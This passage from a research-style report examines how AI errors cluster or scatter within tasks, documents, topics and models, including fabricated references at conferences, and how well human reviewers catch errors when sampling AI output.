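where s sets the time scale and κ the shape. With κ = 1 the hazard rate is constant, and with a smaller κ it falls over time. METR's ratios correspond to a κ of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Hamilton that found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for state-of-the-art models and about 0.37 for humans. It also quotes Ord's more recent view that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

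But the paper argues that these curves can't show how risk changes during a task. They combine tasks of different difficulty, and the hard ones fail first, as vulnerable documents may have in DELEGATE-52. Ord had noted this possibility in a footnote to his original essay. The paper proposes running the same task many times instead. A company that uses an agent for a regular job could do this by running the job 20 times and recording where each run first goes wrong.

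All of these curves concern the first fatal error, because METR's results record only whether the agent completed the task. What happened after an error matters more to a reviewer who has found one. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models became more likely to make mistakes when the text they were working from included their own earlier mistakes, an effect the team calls *self-conditioning*. Larger models were no less prone to it, but the effect weakened when models reasoned at length before answering.

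This seems to contradict the finding that planted errors had almost no effect in the biographies. Two differences may explain it. Each biography had only one planted error, at the start of a text with about 60 facts, whereas a model in a long task can accumulate many errors. Each step of a task also often depends on the previous one, but the next fact in a biography rarely depends on the date of birth. Better reasoning can't explain why the planted errors had so little effect on GPT-4o, because it wasn't among the models that reason at length.

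If self-conditioning occurs, errors bunch after the first one. A reviewer who finds a mistake at step 12 of a long session should check the later steps before the earlier ones. She can also limit the effect by starting a new session for each part of a job. DELEGATE-52 used a new session for every step, and the models still damaged the documents, so a new session doesn't protect against critical failures.

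### Position in a long text

If errors became more frequent towards the end of a text, a reviewer could spend more time on the last pages. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies that found such a rise. The paper's own results show no systematic rise in answers by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. But its plots only cover answers of up to 12 claims, so they provide little evidence about a 50-page report.

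Errors may be less common in the opening. In the unaltered biographies by GPT-4o, about 3% of the facts in the first sentence were wrong, compared with 9% in the rest. First sentences usually contain the best-known facts about a person. Someone who checked only the first sentence of each biography would underestimate the error rate by about two thirds.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied much longer texts in *Lost in Stories*. They gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and had an AI checker look for contradictions, such as a patient named Michael Johnson in his file but Robert Wilson on his identity card. The checker found an average of 0.37 contradictions per story for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.09 for GPT-5. The number rose roughly in line with story length, as one would expect if every page carried about the same risk.

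The team nevertheless reports that contradictions appear around the middle, mostly between 40% and 60% of the way through. The average positions in the paper are weak evidence for this, because an even spread would also put the average near the middle. For six of the seven types of contradiction the paper lists, the average lies between 34% and 49% of the way through, while contradictions spread evenly over a story would have an average position of 50%.

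The checker may also distort the measured positions of errors. It found only 55% of the 1,000 errors that the team planted in 200 stories. If it is more likely to miss a contradiction when the two passages are far apart, it will miss many of the contradictions near the end.

The distance between the two passages matters more for sampling. For most of the listed types, it averaged between 23% and 31% of the story, or more than 2,000 words in a story of 9,000. Each passage looks correct by itself, so a reviewer must read both to notice the contradiction. If she reads a random tenth of the passages, she has about a 1% chance of seeing both. To check for contradictions, she has to sample pairs of statements, which she can do by picking a name or date and searching the text for every other mention of it.

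Li and colleagues found two further signs that contradictions are not purely random. In two of Alibaba's Qwen models, uncertainty about the next word was on average 12% and 19% higher in contradictory passages than in the text as a whole. Readers can't see that uncertainty, but a company that runs the model itself can record it. Some kinds of contradiction also occurred together, with a correlation of 0.30 between errors of factual detail and errors about characters. But the team pooled the stories from all the models to calculate this, so the correlation may only mean that some models make more errors of every kind.

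### When one statement depends on another

Much of the difference between types of output seems to depend on whether later parts build on earlier ones. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, describe an example from Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment. When one model did several analyses of an incident in a single call, an error in an early analysis carried over into the later ones, and the resulting report was "coherent but wrong".

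They start from the usual formula for independent errors, which gives ten items that are each 90% likely to be correct a 35% chance of all being correct. They then warn that the items are not independent, because a model that misreads a requirement early on will get everything that depends on it wrong. They think this can make a flawless output either less or more likely than the formula suggests.

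At the same accuracy per item, however, flawless outputs are more likely when errors occur together, which is why world B had far more flawless documents than world A. A chain of errors makes flawless outputs rarer only if it also lowers overall accuracy. Freeman and colleagues did not measure how strongly errors in their system were correlated, so their case shows that such chains occur but not how often.

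The tests suggest different next steps for a reviewer who has found an error.

| Type of output | How errors fell in the tests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in a short biography | Almost scattered within a response | The next fact or two |
| Document after many edits | Mostly in a few large bursts | The whole document, against the original |
| Long task in one session | More likely after earlier errors | The steps that followed |
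| Long story | Roughly in proportion to length, with no clear evidence on position | Other mentions of the same person, place or date |

A long report can contain several of these types. Suppose the AI that wrote the 1,000-claim report calculated 12 percentages from the wrong column of a table and also got eight unrelated dates wrong. The report has 20 wrong claims but only nine separate mistakes. A reviewer who samples one of the wrong percentages can trace it to the table and find the other 11, but sampling one of the wrong dates tells her something about the error rate and nothing about where the other seven are.

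## Do AI errors bunch by topic, document or model?

Errors scattered throughout a text may still bunch in other ways. A model may do badly on some subjects, repeat one mistake in hundreds of documents, or make most of its errors for the few users who don't check its work. Schneier and Sanders wrote that LLM mistakes don't cluster around topics. That would rule out only the first of these patterns, and it is wrong for at least one common type of output.

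### Invented references by subject

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for lists of academic references in 40 fields of computer science, then had a program look up every title in bibliographic databases and on the web. About half of the 332,000 references didn't exist. The share varied widely by model, from 14% for DeepSeek's to 95% for Tencent's. It also varied by field, from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries, averaged over all the models. DeepSeek's model invented 2.6% of its references in computer vision and 52.5% in a catch-all category.

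Differences this large can show up in a small sample. Ten random references from DeepSeek's computer vision lists would all be real about 77% of the time, while ten from the catch-all category would all be real less than 0.1% of the time.

The rate of invention also differed by the date on the reference. The models invented 28% of the references dated 2000 and 99% of those dated 2025. Some of this rise was inevitable, because the models could hardly have known papers that appeared after their training data ended. The titles that came up repeatedly were famous ones, and Xu and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to invent references to less prominent work.

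A reviewer can see the subject and date of a reference, so she could use both to decide where to look. But she would have had trouble guessing the pattern by subject. Few people would expect digital libraries to be the worst field, or expect xAI's Grok 4 to get every reference wrong in artificial intelligence, where real papers are plentiful. (It had mostly stitched together the example papers in the prompt.)

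The pattern may also be out of date, since all 13 models came out between December 2024 and September 2025. Turning on web search had no consistent effect, but the team reached the models through an intermediary and says this may not have activated the vendors' own search tools. A model that looks up each reference before citing it should be less likely to do badly on obscure work.

### Errors of the same kind

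*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) looked for a different sort of cluster. It tested five small models on four tasks: writing functions in MLIR (a language compilers use internally), writing functions in the programming language TypeScript, designing drug-like molecules, and summarising conversations without revealing private data. Each task has an automatic test of validity, which for code is whether the compiler accepts the output.

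The team first draws 50 to 500 outputs from a model, and the automatic test marks each one valid or invalid. Where the test also gives a reason, the team groups the invalid outputs by reason. A second model, GPT-5.4-mini, compares each group with the valid outputs and writes *filters*, short programs that detect the mistake. The team discards any filter that rejects valid outputs too often or fails to catch invalid ones. It repeats the process twice, because a model that can no longer make its most common mistake may start making another.

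For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B writing MLIR, this produced 20 filters that together caught 74.2% of the invalid outputs. The three most active caught 51.7%, compared with the roughly 11% expected if all 20 had caught equal and separate shares. One filter, which only searched for three operations that don't exist in the language, caught 35% of the errors. Some of the patterns also held on problems the team had not used to write the filters. In one such case, blocking them raised the share of TypeScript functions that compiled from 16% to 70%.

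A reviewer who reads one document at a time could easily miss an error that recurs across documents. Suppose a model writes 100 company reports and always treats a crore, an Indian unit of ten million, as one million. A report might contain one such figure among hundreds of correct ones, so a reviewer who finds it and checks the claims around it will find nothing else wrong. If she searches all 100 reports for the word "crore", she will find every other case in minutes. The intraclass correlation is near 0 if she groups claims by report, but high if she groups them by whether they involve crores.

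It is uncertain how far this extends to ordinary prose. Three of the four tasks were formal, and the team tested the summaries only for leaked private data. A compiler will accept a program that calculates the wrong tax, so these filters provide little evidence about whether factual errors cluster. The results also varied by model and task, with the three most active filters catching between 0% and 75.5% of the invalid outputs. The zero came from Google's Gemma3-12B, whose TypeScript compiled 95% of the time, leaving only 25 failures to learn from. Those failures may have been scattered, or 25 may have been too few to reveal a pattern. Anyone reviewing a model that rarely makes errors will have the same difficulty.

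*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) collects other evidence that models repeat a limited set of mistakes. Researchers in one project sorted the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories, and most failures fell into the few largest. In another project, two categories covered 86% of the failures of 14 models on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises.

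But such figures depend on how researchers draw the categories, as Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge. One of the two HumanEval categories is "AssertionError", the error raised when a program runs but fails one of the exercise's checks. It covers almost any wrong answer, so it doesn't help a reviewer decide where else to look. A filter is a better test of clustering because it has to recognise errors in outputs that nobody has sorted. Arbuzov and colleagues also assume that the number of error types grows very slowly as failures accumulate, but they note that nobody has measured this by counting new types as a sample from one application grows.

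Errors can cluster in such hidden ways without any AI. Xu and colleagues checked published papers and found one reference with the same wrong title in 16 of them. They think the error came from OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, where the "cite" button returned that title. A reviewer who found the error in one paper would have no reason to suspect that paper's other references, but she could search other papers for the wrong title.

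### How many papers should have two invented references?

References also make it possible to test whether errors bunch by document, because they are easy to count. The test compares the actual counts with those that chance would produce. Suppose N documents contain E errors in total, and each error is equally likely to be in any of them. The average is then λ = E/N errors per document, and the share of documents with exactly k errors closely follows the *Poisson distribution*:

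P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Subtracting the shares with no errors and with one error gives the share with two or more:

P(2 or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

If errors occur independently at an average of λ per document, the share of documents with two or more errors is close to λ²/2 for small λ. With an average of one error per 100 documents, about one document in 20,000 should have two or more.

GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 fabricated references, each verified by a human expert. Xu and colleagues did a similar count for 56,381 papers from eight conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 739 references that didn't exist or had seriously wrong details. The expected figures below come from the Poisson formula.

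| | GPTZero's list | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average per paper (λ) | 0.0207 | 0.0131 |
| Papers with at least one, expected by chance | 99 | 734 |
| Papers with at least one, counted | 51 | 604 |
| Papers with two or more, expected by chance | 1 | 5 |
| Papers with two or more, counted | 29 | 68 |

Bad references bunch in both collections. On GPTZero's list, 22 papers have one bad reference, 25 have two, and the remaining four have 4, 5, 6 and 13. Of these 100 references, 78 share a paper with at least one other, compared with about two expected by chance. A reviewer who finds one invented reference therefore has good reason to check the whole bibliography. A clean sample is weaker evidence about the rest, because if two of a paper's 40 references are invented, a random check of ten will miss both 56% of the time.

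Long bibliographies offer more opportunities for error, but this explains little of the bunching. Even if the standard deviation of their lengths equalled the average length, the expected number of papers with two or more errors would only double.

GPTZero sells the tool it used for this count and says it is now working with another conference, ICLR, to review submissions. It gains from finding many fabrications, though not obviously from finding them in the same papers. A more serious problem is that the list is incomplete. Shmatko and colleagues call the entries examples and say they found hundreds, and Fortune (2026) also reported hundreds, in at least 53 papers. The comment on one entry mentions another fabricated reference in the same paper that isn't listed. Oddly, 25 papers have two entries but none has exactly three, which may mean the company usually stopped at two examples.

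Still, the missing references are unlikely to make the counts consistent with chance. For 29 papers to have two or more fabricated references by chance, there would have to be about 550 across the conference. Even then, the expected number of papers with at least four would be 0.03, and the list has four such papers.

Xu and colleagues found weaker but clear bunching. Their collection includes papers from before ChatGPT and references that people got wrong, so it doesn't show how much of the bunching is due to AI. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, found 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, including seven in one paper. That averages 2.1 per affected paper, while rare errors that fell at random would average barely more than one.

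A high count isn't necessarily evidence of bunching. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two references that were probably fabricated. That is far more than GPTZero listed, but chance alone would produce it if papers averaged 0.36 fabricated references each. This average is 0.9% of references if each paper has 39, the average in the collection that Xu and colleagues used. *Phantom References* puts the rate usually below 1%, so this result may be consistent with scattered errors. Better evidence for bunching is that some papers had five or more probably fabricated references. At an average of 0.36, chance should produce such a paper only about once every five years at a conference the size of NeurIPS.

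### Which authors used AI?

Bunching by paper may only show which authors used AI for their references and didn't check the results. Suppose a model helped write the bibliographies of 65 of the NeurIPS papers, these contained an average of 1.54 fabricated references each, scattered at random among the 65 papers, and the other papers had none. About 21 papers would then have one fabricated reference and 30 would have two or more. GPTZero's list has 22 and 29. The figures 65 and 1.54 were chosen to match the list's totals, but that didn't guarantee the right split between papers with one fabrication and papers with several. Random scatter at this rate doesn't explain the paper with 13 fabrications or the absence of papers with exactly three.

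So the errors within AI-written bibliographies could be mostly scattered, even though they bunch across the conference as a whole. A reviewer who found one invented reference could infer that a model had probably helped with the bibliography. If she already knew that and the model's error rate, then by Mood's theorem finding one error wouldn't change how many she should expect among the unchecked references.

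*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) also explains GPTZero's list by how authors used AI. In this account, most consulted it cautiously and ended up with one or two fabrications, while the four worst papers came from authors who relied on it heavily. Four papers are too few to establish a separate group. GPTZero's scan of the prose doesn't support the explanation either, because it marks some papers as probably written partly or mostly by AI, but none of those four. Their authors may have written the text themselves and used a model only for the bibliography, or the scan may have missed the AI text.

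AI use differs widely between groups of papers. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* reports that 28.2% of 969 submissions got the maximum score from an AI detector, which indicates substantial AI use in many parts of the text. The same detector had classed only 1% of the papers accepted by ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. Use also changes over time. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with fabricated references at three series of computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. Errors can therefore bunch by venue and year even if the models' error rates stay the same.

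### Wrong answers that models share

Different models can also make the same error. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On Helm, a public leaderboard with results for 71 models, the models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

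Two models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the team controlled for company and architecture. On Helm, when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, agreement was about 5.5 percentage points higher, and the difference was larger if the other model was also accurate.

The paper doesn't test why models make the same mistakes. It cites research that found similar internal representations in different models, which could lead them to the same wrong answers. The questions may also be responsible. Accurate models get the easy questions right, so the ones they still miss are more likely to have a tempting wrong option. The answer key may also be wrong for some of them, so two good models could both give the right answer and be marked wrong. Tempting options fool people too, so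 random choice is a low standard of comparison. The study doesn't measure how often people share wrong answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since an unusually harsh rating makes every model look too generous.

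Errors that models share can still be scattered within each document. Suppose five models each write the 1,000-claim report, and each version has 20 errors at random places. Twelve of those errors are wrong figures that appear in all five versions, perhaps because many websites give them. A reviewer who reads one version will find only isolated errors. She won't find the 12 shared errors by comparing versions, because all five agree. Anyone who uses one model to check another has the same problem.

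Models may share errors less often in open-ended work, where there are more ways to be wrong than in a multiple-choice test. When Xu and colleagues repeated their requests to the same model, invented references were less likely than real ones to come up again. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni's filters for MLIR caught 69% of the invalid outputs from the model they were written for, but only 24% of those from other models. The gap was smaller for summaries, at 83% and 68%, because leaking names was the most common mistake for every model. A team that switches models may find that some known error patterns still apply, but it has to test them again.

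## Can reviewers see where AI output is weak?

Clusters of errors help a reviewer only if she can find them. She rarely has error rates by subject or a list of the authors who used AI, so she usually relies on quality cues such as clumsy prose. These cues fail when the few documents that contain most of the errors look just like the rest.

### Fluency, sources and confidence

Grammar is a poor guide to the quality of AI answers, because it is nearly always good. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), models answered requests written in more and less fluent English. Less fluent requests led to worse answers, as rated by an AI judge, but the grammar of the answers hardly changed, so a reader who saw only the answers would have had little warning. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), in which people evaluated models' answers over several rounds, reports that fluent wording and the way a model cites sources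 strongly influenced the evaluators and could hide factual errors.

A mention of sources can reassure a reader without giving her anything to check. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. Among answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and received a reply from the user, 31.9% invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The saved conversations may have lost some links that users could see, so the real gap may be smaller.

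A model's stated confidence doesn't help much either. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of a small Google model, calls such statements "systematically uninformative". The probabilities a model assigns to its own words separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the confidence of two reasoning models depended more on the phrasing of their reasoning than on its accuracy. In one model, confidence was higher when its reasoning included words such as "perhaps".

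So a model's internal confidence may contain useful information about its errors that readers can't get from its prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people's confidence in answers tracked accuracy less well than the models' internal confidence did. The gap narrowed when the researchers picked explanations whose wording matched that internal confidence, but ordinary users don't get explanations selected this way.

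### Difficulty as a warning sign

With human work, reviewers also check the difficult parts more closely. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) made one of the few direct comparisons of how well difficulty predicts errors by people and by a model. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage of people who got it wrong. People averaged 67% correct and, by definition, did worse on the harder problems. ChatGPT (the 3.5 version of August 2023) got 82% right and missed roughly one problem in five whether people found the problem easy or hard.

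Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found a somewhat different pattern in several families of models. Questions people found easy were also easier for the models. But making the models larger and training them to follow instructions did not produce a range of easy questions that users could safely leave unchecked.

Those results come from older models, and difficulty may better predict the errors of newer ones. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, the models answered nearly every question correctly, and most of their few errors were on questions that required probabilistic reasoning or involved changing scientific knowledge. A reviewer can recognise both kinds of question in advance. However, this was a multiple-choice test, and a model may still get a simple date wrong in a long report.

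A model may not even repeat a good result on a second attempt at the same task. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models on preparing assessments, with three runs each. Several made no errors in the runs they finished but failed the task entirely in another. A reviewer would probably notice a total failure, but she couldn't have predicted it from one error-free run.

### What people infer from a few answers

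A reviewer who has just seen clean output has to decide what else to trust. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make this decision. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The team collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

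For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the team trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's minds and used it to choose more such pairs. The model predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. People also extended results between subjects that seem related, such as chemistry and metabolism, but not from a television sitcom to arithmetic.

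This way of generalizing can fail even between nearly identical questions. Meta's Llama 2 70B correctly identified which position Claire was playing after some football players swapped places. People who saw this became more confident that it could do the same for Alice, but it got that question wrong.

Vafa and colleagues also scored how well people's predicted beliefs matched the performance of eight models. GPT-4 scored best (0.569) when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst (0.379) when wrong answers counted 99 times as much. The team concludes that more capable models can mislead people more when mistakes have serious consequences. But at the heavier weighting all the scores were close, and the highest, for the much smaller Alpaca, was 0.392. With wrong answers weighted so heavily, the score is almost entirely the average probability people would give to a wrong answer being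 wrong, so a score of 0.38 or 0.39 means that on average they would give a wrong answer a little over a 60% chance of being right. This is a serious problem with all eight models, and the differences between them are small by comparison.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people assume that the problems they find hard are also hard for AI. The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest mathematics problems and 65% of the hardest. Its actual success rate was about the same for both, so they overestimated it on the easy problems and underestimated it on the hard ones.

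Participants then saw ChatGPT solve or fail one problem and re-estimated its chances on another. In the paper's regression, a success on a problem people typically find hard raised the estimate by about 13 percentage points more than a success on a typical easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered the estimate by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Both reactions were mistaken because ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people find a problem, though they would make sense for a human pupil.

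More experience didn't fully correct them. In another experiment, 117 participants made 60 choices between a person and an AI, and learned after each one whether their pick had succeeded. People did better on the easy problems (78% against 66%), and the AI did better on the hard ones (66% against 23%). When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% when it was an anonymous "black box".

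How odd a mistake looks also affects people's trust in a model. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real failures by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Asked which brand of car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install the seat, or it might recommend baby food. The drop in parents' confidence was about 80% larger after the odder failures, like the second, although other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless. A reviewer may lose faith in a model that writes about cabbages eating goats and forgive one that puts Ghana in the wrong place in an index, even if both make errors at the same rate.

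Not every experiment finds such a strong effect. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Whether the errors they had seen were on simple or complex diagrams did not significantly affect their bids.

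The number of errors affected bids, but surprisingly little. If participants had expected the same error rate to continue and had bid the expected value, bids would have dropped from 45 cents after one error to 25 cents after five. The actual averages were 27 and 21 cents. Some of the difference may be due to caution or to participants' doubts about the prompts they had to write. But *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also found that people adjusted their beliefs in the right direction after seeing an AI succeed or fail, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. Similarly, *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research on older kinds of automation as showing that people rely more on more reliable systems, though less than the reliability justifies.

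People therefore seem to pay too little attention to how many errors they have seen and, in some experiments, too much to what kind. When errors are scattered, they should give more weight to the number and less to the kind. A reviewer who finds 20 difficult claims correct has learned something about the error rate of difficult claims, but she can't assume that simple dates and sums are safer. An auditor who sets aside an isolated error makes a similar mistake by judging the error on its features instead of counting it.

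### What people check

Most people say they check AI output at least some of the time. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), many in a representative sample of 1,503 Americans reported checking, for example by comparing answers with other websites. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify model output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. One selective checker said, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me".

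That strategy depends on wrong answers seeming wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested this by recording how people verified right and wrong answers from a model. When the answers had no uncertainty markings, the experiment found no significant difference in how people verified the two. When the display marked how uncertain the model was about individual relations in its answer, participants searched the web to check 34% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones. This was an improvement, but they still didn't search for about two thirds of the wrong answers.

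Logs of real conversations show less checking than people report, but the logs don't capture checking done outside the chat. In Biswas and Lin's data, users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges that gave them something to check. An AI classifier sorted the replies, and Biswas and Lin didn't establish how many challenges the classifier missed.

Biswas and Lin found that users checked and disputed answers more often in some conversations than in others. Within a conversation, one challenge only weakly predicted that the user would challenge the next answer. Their data don't show which answers were right, so they can't be used to determine whether people stop checking after a run of correct answers.

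*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students. Those who had repeatedly come across invented court cases rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, while those who had never come across one rated it at 2.8. People may check less until they encounter an error, or those who check more may find more invented cases.

The clearest example of misplaced trust is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The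 experiment compares right with wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how much the ten correct suggestions at the start contributed to the drop.

### Which errors reviewers miss

Doctors' edits to AI drafts of medical notes are a good test of ordinary reviewing. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 of 960 notes unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 2% to 69% between individual doctors. These figures don't show how many errors remained, since some of the unedited notes may have been correct.

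*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* audited 50 drafts and found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied, and six omissions. Six doctors worked from the draft containing the invention. Five removed it, and the least experienced left it in. Omissions are harder to notice because, as the review *For the record* points out, the doctor has to recognise what is absent. But when the same six doctors wrote the notes without AI, they also left out the same items 58% of the time, which suggests that most of the items were not very important.

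Human review can still remove many errors. *For the record* cites a study of notes made by speech recognition in which review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often look out of place, which may make them easier to spot than a fluent false statement. Results for AI-written notes can be much worse. *One note in three* (2026) cites a vendor's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was right every time, the clinicians missed errors in about three quarters of the faulty notes. But the vendor has an interest in that conclusion, and some of the extra findings may be false alarms.

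Planted errors give a firmer figure because the researchers know where the errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's judgements of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct judgements. At those rates, a reviewer who read all of the 1,000-claim report with its 20 errors would flag about nine of the errors and 98 correct claims. The reviewer would have to look up every flagged claim to tell them apart.

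*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared aids for people checking AI answers against a document. Explanations written by a language model made checking faster, but people relied on the answers more and detected fewer wrong ones. Relevant passages from the document also saved time and didn't have this drawback, although reading the whole document may be more accurate for complex questions.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

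A reviewer may also catch a smaller share of errors as the model improves and errors become rarer. People searching for something miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2005 with a visual search task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

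By those figures, a searcher would miss 35 targets in 1,000 images at the higher rate and only three at the lower one. A document with rarer errors will therefore probably still have fewer left after review. But when errors are rare, a reviewer's failure to find one is weaker evidence that there was none.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted stronger evidence before reporting one, but there was no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from other items. The average shift in the evidence threshold was large, at 1.8 standard deviations. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated this average.

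The effect was stronger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of AI text seldom get feedback this quickly, so the effect may be weaker for them than the laboratory figures suggest. Reviewers who check each claim against its source also rely less than people scanning images on noticing that something is wrong.

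*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same effect in a closer case, people who label data for AI systems meant to detect rare events. In one study, individual labellers missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items were targets, and combining more people's judgements then made matters worse. For example, if each of three independent reviewers misses 60% of errors, a majority vote misses 65%. Flagging an item when any one reviewer objects would miss only 22%, but it would raise more false alarms.

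Remedies for missing rare targets have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts with many targets and feedback, and it also increased false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets. From an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that lapses of attention cause most of the misses. If they are right, shorter reviewing sessions might help.

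Checking less when errors are rare can also be a deliberate and sensible choice. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on financial drafts, counting each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours (600 minutes). Nine lookups came to 27 minutes, so checking everything was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. When told the true rate, the AI reviewer checked more as the rate rose, though not in the way the paper's theory predicted.

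### A clean sample from an imperfect reviewer

The sampling formulas so far have assumed that the reviewer recognises every error she samples. Suppose she catches only a share c of them. A randomly chosen claim then produces a recorded error with probability c × p instead of p, and the chance of a clean sample is

(1 − c × p)^n

A catch rate of 60% is realistic. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes that researchers had planted in scientific papers. The checker did best on formulas, where it found 67% of the mistakes, and worst on cross-references, where it found 54%.

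The table applies different catch rates to the 1,000-claim report. The second column assumes that 20 of its claims are wrong.

| Share of sampled errors she catches | Chance that 50 checks look clean | Upper bound on the error rate after 50 clean checks | Clean checks needed for the bound in the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35% | 6% | 50 |
| 80% | 44% | 7% | 63 |
| 60% | 54% | 10% | 85 |
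| 40% | 67% | 15% | 128 |

At a catch rate of 60%, more than half of her samples would look clean, instead of about a third. If she used the ordinary rule of three, she would report that at most 6% of claims were wrong, but her evidence only supports a limit of 10%. Estimates from samples with errors in them are also too low. If 2% of claims are wrong, she will record an average of 1.2% as wrong.

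She can correct for this as Gilb's reviewers do, by dividing by her catch rate, which she can measure by having someone plant known errors. But if half of the claims in that test are wrong, she may catch a much larger share of the errors than she does in her ordinary work. With the miss rates from Wolfe's experiment, she would catch 93% of errors in the test but only 70% in practice. She would then put the upper bound at about 6%, when it should be 8%.

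## Which sampling designs measure a low, scattered error rate?

A reviewer who knows her catch rate can correct for the errors she misses, but she still has to choose which claims to check. She can estimate the error rate well even when errors are scattered, and some sampling designs give a much better estimate than others for the same number of checks.

### Setting the sample size

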